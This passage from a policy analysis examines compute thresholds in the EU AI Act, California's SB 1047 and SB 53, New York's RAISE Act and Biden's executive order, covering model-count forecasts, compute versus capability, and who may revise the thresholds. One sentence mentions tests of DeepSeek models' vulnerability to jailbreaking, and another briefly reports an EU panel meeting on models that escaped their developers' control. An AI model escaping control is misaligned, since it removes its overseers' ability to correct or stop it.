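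Both counts should rise quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that the computation available for AI would grow about fourfold each year. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models, and for later years 30 per cent. They then divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations and the range that contained 90 per cent of them.

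| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The known totals, 33 and at least three, are far below the forecast for the end of 2026, but they are too old and incomplete to show that the forecast was wrong. The count of 33 is 18 months old. If developers had kept announcing two models a month, it would now be about 69, close to the forecast's median. Most of the data for the higher threshold are missing. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were all released in 2026 and are likely candidates.

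A second forecast gives similar numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. But both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023 and found every actual count inside their 90 per cent range, but this was an easy test because they had fitted the method to data from those same years.

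Neither forecast counts the models that a law would cover. Some models above 10^25 operations never reach the EU market, and some may not be general-purpose. But companies can also push an existing model over the threshold with further training. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. If that training supplied about a quarter of the compute behind Cursor's Composer 2, as a Cursor executive said, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU threshold.

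### Whether compute still predicts capability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists that score and Epoch's compute estimates for nine models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (estimate) | Accurate to within a factor of | Index score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10 | 126 | Yes | No |
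| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 | 133 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3 | 140 | No | No |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 10 | 139 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 10 | 138 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 30 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 30 | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 10 | 148 | No | No |
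| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10 | 150 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a strong model below both thresholds, because DeepSeek published the figures needed to calculate its total training computation. Released 21 months after the original GPT-4, it scored seven points higher with about a sixth as much computation. The EU presumption would apply to GPT-4 but not to DeepSeek-V3.

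The further training in reasoning that turned V3 into R1 took even less computation. According to Epoch AI's figures, it added about 6 per cent to the total and raised the score by almost another seven points. The estimates are rough, but R1's total includes V3's training, so an error in V3's figure would affect both and wouldn't change the comparison much. R1 scored about the same as Grok 3, which xAI released a month later and trained with around a hundred times as much computation.

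OpenAI also used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers used to spend about a hundred times as much computation on pre-training as on later training. From around September 2024, new reasoning techniques let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for later training could be matched by one that cost $20 million and $2 million.

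OpenAI could therefore either refine a smaller model heavily or apply the new techniques to one as large as GPT-4.5. The second option needed more time and experiments than OpenAI could spare with competitors close behind. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the actual figure is 6.6 × 10^25.

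If that estimate is right, SB 53's definition includes GPT-4.5 but not the much stronger GPT-5. GPT-5 came out before the law took effect, but a company that released a similar model today wouldn't have to publish a transparency report on it or cover it in its risk framework. GPT-5 isn't an exception. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models took less than three times its compute. Three times GPT-4's total is 6.3 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one.

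Open-weight models have since come close to GPT-5 with less training compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, says that V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting matches the best closed models on many measures. In Epoch AI's index, V4-Pro scores higher than all three models known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, although its lead over Grok 4 is within the margin of error. V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3 per cent below the EU threshold, so the true figure could easily be on either side, while Kimi K2.5 is further below.

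Some evidence still links compute to capability, at least among models of the same age. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro has far more factual knowledge than the smaller V4-Flash, and attributes this to its larger number of parameters. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 have the highest scores in Epoch AI's table, at about 161. Their developers have a great deal of hardware and may well have used more than 10^26 operations to train each model. If so, the American threshold selects the leading closed models better now than it did in 2025.

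Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that companies were increasing the compute used for reasoning training so fast that it would soon take up a large share of their budgets, and that total training compute would then start growing again. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there seems to be no public estimate of its training compute.

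These results support much of a critique made before SB 1047 was vetoed. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters.

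That comparison was weaker than it seemed, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A model with a twentieth of the parameters and twenty times the data takes the same amount of computation to train. R1 and Grok 3 are much better evidence for Hooker's point, because they differ in compute itself. Other parts of her critique are out of date. She objected that no deployed model met the American threshold, which stopped being true seven months later. She also objected that the laws didn't specify how to count operations, but the European Commission has since done so in detail.

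### Computation at the time of use

A developer or user can also improve a model's answers without any more training, by letting it work longer on each one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this extra work with pre-training. It counts in orders of magnitude, so each step is a factor of ten:

Effective pre-training = actual pre-training + 0.7 × extra computation per task

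Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times the normal computation on a task. Each tenfold increase in computation on the task adds 0.7 to the exponent, so four of them raise it from 24 to 26.8. The model should therefore perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10^27 operations.

By the same rule, DeepSeek-V3 would need about five times its normal computation per task to perform like a model at the EU threshold, and about 130 times to perform like one at the American threshold. Both increases are within reach, since OpenAI has demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

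The rule is only approximate. With many techniques, extra computation eventually stops helping, and the benefit depends on the task. Ord says it is greatest where a solution is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. An attacker can easily test whether a software exploit works, but testing a newly designed virus requires a laboratory. The extra computation also costs money every time, so a small model used this way is dangerous mainly when its users can pay for it.

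If this computation counted toward the legal total, the total would depend on how people used the model. The same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and developers would have no way to know before training whether a model would be covered. Ord suggests keeping 10^26 and adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to make good use of extra computation. That would cover R1, Kimi K2.5 and V4-Pro, but also many weaker reasoning models from small developers, whom the state laws were meant to spare.

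### Whether capability predicts danger

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out a developer's safeguards. If two models have the same abilities, the one whose safeguards are easier to bypass is more dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't cover DeepSeek's models, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU and Biden's order deliberately, and with good reason, ignored safeguards when classifying models, so their definitions reflect what a model could do, regardless of how likely it is to do it.

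The kind of capability matters too. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list are video generators: OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google DeepMind's Veo. People can use them for fraud and propaganda, but they seem unlikely to help anyone make a nerve agent. For more ordinary harms, the thresholds are much too high. Hooker cites research showing that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these effects already appear in models far below either threshold.

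Some evidence also suggests that a jump in capability doesn't quickly lead to widespread harm. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was one of the models whose skill at cyberattacks worried the US government. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports polls from June and September that found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents. The polls are weak reassurance, because a survey of the public wouldn't pick up an attack on a few power stations, and export controls removed the model from public access three days after its release.

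A model's capability is a reasonable guide to the most harm it could do, which is what laws on catastrophic risk are mainly about, but it doesn't predict well how much harm will actually result.

### Models below the threshold

The best-known objection to leaving out smaller models is in Governor Newsom's veto message on SB 1047. Newsom, who later signed SB 53, wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

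He described the gap accurately. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 operations and found none, so neither threshold currently selects any of the specialised models that worry people most. But in his message he gave no example of such a model that was already as dangerous as he feared, and could say only that one might emerge.

A year later he signed SB 53, which again left out small specialised models and does not take into account the setting in which people use a model. He most likely signed it because it imposes lighter duties. It has no shutdown requirement, and the California State Assembly lists the removal of independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Adding small specialised models would have covered more developers when legislators were trying to narrow the bill.

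Supporters of SB 53 also defend its narrow coverage as a benefit. Lawfare says the law puts the heaviest burdens on the most powerful and potentially riskiest companies, and Brookings says it avoids burdening the wider industry. Those are good reasons for a size threshold, but they don't address the gap that Newsom described in his veto message. California accepted that gap because closing it would have placed duties on the developers the state wanted to protect.

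Supporters of compute thresholds also reply, more generally, that a threshold is only a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", because regulators can use both. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued, when GPT-4 was still a leading model, that regulators should watch the models with the most compute because dangerous abilities would probably appear there first. On this view, it doesn't matter much if a smaller model catches up later, because the authorities will already know what to expect.

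Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that any ability seen at the frontier would probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. By autumn 2026 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Six months would give enough warning to fix some software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. GLM-5.3's training compute isn't public, so the model may be above or below either threshold.

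The argument also assumes that the most capable model is among those trained with the most compute, and for part of 2025 it apparently wasn't. If a first filter misses a dangerous model, the law needs another way to cover it.

### Covering too many models and missing dangerous ones

The EU is at greater risk of covering too many models. Its threshold is the lower of the two, and its list of presumed systemic-risk models should include many that are no longer near the frontier. GPT-4, for example, scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a free open-weight model from 2025, scores 141 and was trained with about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold. If Kumar and Manning are right, the number of models above 10^25 will more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and the number of rebuttals could grow too.

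The EU is less likely to miss a dangerous model permanently, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. If DeepSeek's own total for V4-Pro's training compute turns out to be under 10^25 floating-point operations, V4-Pro is the sort of model that power is meant for.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are more likely than the EU's law to miss dangerous models. Their threshold is ten times higher, and neither law lets an official add a particular model that falls below it. By Epoch AI's estimates, most of the best models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have fallen below the threshold. Both laws also cover some models that are no longer impressive. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, for example, now score slightly below gpt-oss-120b. This second mistake places little burden on developers, because the basic duties are a short report and notices of serious incidents.

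The final version of SB 1047 would have missed more models than SB 53 because of its cost condition, and its audits and shutdown duties would have burdened the developers of any harmless models it covered. The first version of the RAISE Act had the same cost condition, but its distillation clause would have covered some of the smaller models that SB 53 leaves out. Biden's order was the least likely to miss biological models because it set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for them, and developers it wrongly included only had to file reports.

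A moving threshold would help with only one of these errors. Hooker proposed setting it each year at a percentile of that year's models. Kumar and Manning tested a version that covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and found that it would select 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Under this rule, the threshold today would be about 5 × 10^25, based on Grok 4, the largest known run. It would exclude models like GPT-4 and still cover models like GPT-5, but V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 would be even further below the threshold than they are now.

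*Training Compute Thresholds* presents "effective compute", which adjusts a model's total for improvements in training methods, as a more promising measure. If methods had become ten times as efficient since 2023, V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 operations would count as 9.7 × 10^25, well above GPT-4's total. But someone would have to work out how efficient each developer's methods were, most reliably by testing the finished model. Developers would then no longer know before training whether the law applied, and giving them that knowledge was the main reason for counting operations.

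## Who may change the definition

President Biden's order gave the Commerce Department the power to update its threshold, and the EU Act gives the European Commission the power to update the EU's. California legislators considered giving state officials this power in both SB 1047 and SB 53, but SB 53 as enacted leaves it with the legislature.

| Text | Who can change the definition without a new law | What they can change | Result so far |
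|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | All the technical conditions for reporting | A proposed rule that kept 10^26; never finished |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | The compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators | Still 10^25 in July 2026 |
| SB 1047, final version | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | The compute figures from 2027, but not the dollar figures | Never law |
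| SB 53 | Nobody; the Department of Technology advises | Nothing | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Apparently nobody | Nothing | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

Biden's figure of 10^26 was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set permanent conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent AI companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. On 11 September, it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024).

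The bureau was free to choose any number and proposed 10^26 again. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, so it had little reason to cover fewer. It expected more companies to exceed them as the technology advanced, and wrote that later updates might limit the increase.

Companies would have had to email the bureau every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about security, ownership of the weights and red-team results. The rule would have covered "any AI model training run" of that size, so it would have applied to a video generator too, although the bureau described the rule as aimed at dual-use foundation models.

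The proposed rule also referred to a single run, not a cumulative total. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold in SB 53, but it would have exceeded the proposed rule's threshold only if the two stages counted as one run.

The proposal was also clearer than the state laws about how to count combined operations. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which the bureau counted as two operations. A developer that counted the step as one could have reported a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 8 × 10^25.

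The proposal changed the test for computing clusters more than the test for models. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It kept the capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second but excluded the added speed from sparsity, a feature that lets chips skip some calculations involving zeros. Nvidia's advertised speed for the H100 doubles with sparsity, so at 16-bit precision a cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold instead of about 51,000. The bureau left models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, to a separate survey.

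Most of the controversy concerned the bureau's authority, which it based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), part of a libertarian advocacy group, called this an abuse of the law and asked the bureau to withdraw the rule. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, replied that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal, because the Act defines national defence very broadly.

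Bullock also thought a lawsuit unlikely, since the companies with the best standing to sue hadn't objected in principle. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on what the bureau could ask and how it could use the answers. He expected some version of the rule to survive unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked the order about three months after the comment period closed. There appears to be no final rule and no formal notice withdrawing the proposal.

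### How the Commission can change the EU threshold

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of an EU law without a new law from the Parliament and Council. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and indicators.

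Under Article 97 of the Act, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts a delegated act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. Either can block the delegated act alone, the Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority of governments. Neither can amend it. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and the Parliament preferred 5 × 10^25, the Parliament would have to accept 10^26 or reject the change and keep 10^25.

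The Parliament or Council can also revoke the power at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

"Shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when the duty applies, and there is no deadline. A member state could sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would probably lose because the wording gives the Commission so much discretion.

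The Act is also vague about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Its two examples of relevant change are algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only the leading developers.

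### Calls to raise it

Recent pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a July 2025 statement by the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. They said they had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. In June 2025, Epoch AI had already counted 12 developers with models above 10^25 operations.

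The drafters suggested four remedies: a new threshold, a faster way to contest the presumption, thresholds based on something other than compute, and a statement of enforcement priorities. The Commission could issue enforcement priorities without a delegated act, reducing the burden on older models while keeping the current threshold.

That summer, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments in September on plans to update the threshold. In October, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Training Compute Thresholds* by Erben and colleagues, an outside study that doesn't represent the Commission's position. It shares its title and one author with Heim and Koessler's earlier paper. The study recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover too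 many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk.

Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Training compute for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so raising the threshold once wouldn't be enough. A threshold that started at 10^26 and kept pace with fourfold growth would reach 4 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 × 10^27 after two.

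They considered three ways to keep it current:

- **A formula**, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. This needs no decision, but a company could move everyone's threshold by choosing what to disclose. If the largest known run were 5 × 10^26 and a company announced one of 10^27, the threshold would double overnight.
- **Reviews at fixed intervals**, which are predictable but can be too slow, and which companies can plan their releases around.
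- **Continuous assessment** by a permanent expert body, which can react quickly but needs more staff and makes the rules harder to predict.

The study leans towards the third option, with reviews twice a year. It also suggests publishing a projected range for future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and a change partway through could catch a developer unprepared.

Article 97 makes it hard to change the number that often. If the Commission adopted an act on 1 January 2027, it would normally take effect in April, or in July if the Parliament or Council asked for more time. By July, at the growth rate in the study, the largest training runs would have doubled in size, and the next review would be due. The Commission would need to set each number for the models it expected six months or a year later.

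Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would also give the Commission more models to assess individually. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption would no longer apply to a model like it. According to the study, the Commission can designate capable models below the threshold. It doesn't appear to have used that power yet.

### Why the EU number hasn't moved

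In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission note. The article's headline listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to postpone. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

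The Parliament and Council could have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the Act in July through their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They instead addressed other problems, such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendment to Article 51, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold since then.

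The scientific panel could give the Commission a reason to act. Its 60 members took up their posts in June 2026, and their remit includes model classification, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The fields the Commission recruited for include compute measurement. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control, a more urgent problem than the threshold.

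The Commission moves faster when a number isn't in the Act. Between consulting on its 2025 guidelines and publishing them, it changed both its criterion for general-purpose models and its threshold for modifications, without having to ask the Parliament or Council. This suggests that the procedure partly explains the delay in changing the Act's threshold. Timing may also have contributed, because a higher threshold adopted in early 2026 would have released some providers from the rules just before enforcement began.

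### California's retreat from delegation

SB 1047 originally provided for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Amendments in June 2024 would have given the Division power to change the definition of a covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Division would have issued regulations updating the definition to cover the models most likely to enable critical harms. It could have changed both compute figures, 10^26 for models trained from scratch and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuned ones.

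Only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost condition, so the Division couldn't have extended the law to models trained from scratch for less than that, however far it lowered the compute figure. But in June the definition set no minimum cost for fine-tuned versions of covered models. If the Division had lowered the compute figure for fine-tuning from 3 × 10^25 to 10^22, a small company that spent about $10,000, at Clark's rate, fine-tuning a covered model would have become the developer of a new one. Open-source developers therefore had some reason to worry about the delegated power, even if no regulator was likely to go that far.

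The June version also provided for fees on developers' annual certifications to pay the Division's costs. The Division would have had a reason to cover more companies, since it could decide how many paid the fees. However, it would have been supervised by the Board of Frontier Models, which included members from industry and the open-source community.

The final bill dropped the Division and gave the power to the Government Operations Agency. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the board had to approve all the agency's regulations. The board grew from five members to nine, with seats for specialists in AI safety, weapons and the security of critical infrastructure. Starting in 2027, the agency could change the compute figures but neither dollar figure, which now included a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. The agency could therefore have narrowed the law's coverage considerably,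 but widened it only as far as the dollar conditions allowed.

SB 53 changed in a similar way in 2025. An earlier version let the Attorney General issue regulations adjusting which developers the bill covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the September amendments meant to address opponents' concerns. The Attorney General also enforces the law, so the same official could have changed which developers it covered and sued them for violations.

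Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology assesses the evidence each year and recommends whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The revenue figure is therefore open to review, unlike the dollar figures in SB 1047. The department can only recommend changes, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. It isn't clear whether the department has circulated a draft.

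If the legislature passed an ordinary bill in 2027 to adopt the department's recommended definition, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the recommendation. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a threshold that was right when recommended would be four times too low by then.

New York's amended RAISE Act copies SB 53's figures into the statute and doesn't appear to let the state's new oversight office replace them. A general power to write rules for carrying out the act wouldn't let the office do so, because a New York agency can't override a number the legislature has enacted. The office might still be able to clarify how developers should count.

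### Certainty, expansion and delay

A fixed number lets developers plan. A company that starts a four-month training run of 8 × 10^25 operations knows it will stay below the American threshold. If an agency could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in the third month, the company might have to write a risk framework for a model it had expected to be exempt. Advance notice and a rule that changes apply only to new training runs would solve most of this problem, so the need to plan is a better argument for limiting an agency's power to change the threshold than for denying it that power.

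Opponents also worry that officials will use this power to regulate ever more companies. So far, neither of the two bodies that have held it has done that. The Commerce Department proposed the figure it already had, and the Commission has kept its threshold unchanged while experts pressed for a higher one, which would cover fewer models. Two cases over three years are limited evidence, and a serious accident involving a small model could easily create pressure to lower the threshold.

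The risk of regulatory capture is harder to judge. A large developer might lobby for a higher threshold to exempt its own models, or for a lower one to burden smaller rivals. There is little evidence of either in the companies' comments on the Commerce rule, which, as Bullock describes them, were mostly about deadlines, confidentiality and the scope of questions. Erben and colleagues' concern about selective disclosure seems more realistic, because companies already decide which compute figures to publish.

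The legal objection to the Commerce rule never reached a court. The rule depended on an executive order, and a new president could revoke the order without showing that it was unlawful. A power granted by statute is much harder to remove, as the EU example shows, but officials may still not use it.

Delay has been the more common problem. New York's is the only one of these definitions to change after signature. The legislature amended it three months after Governor Hochul signed the first version, and acted quickly because she had made the changes a condition of signing. The amendment is therefore little evidence of how soon legislators would revise a settled law because a numerical threshold had become outdated.

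A duty to report on a threshold may help keep it up to date, even if the agency reporting has no power to change it. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission leave the 10^25 threshold in place for years without explaining why, whereas California's Department of Technology must tell the legislature every year whether 10^26 still makes sense.
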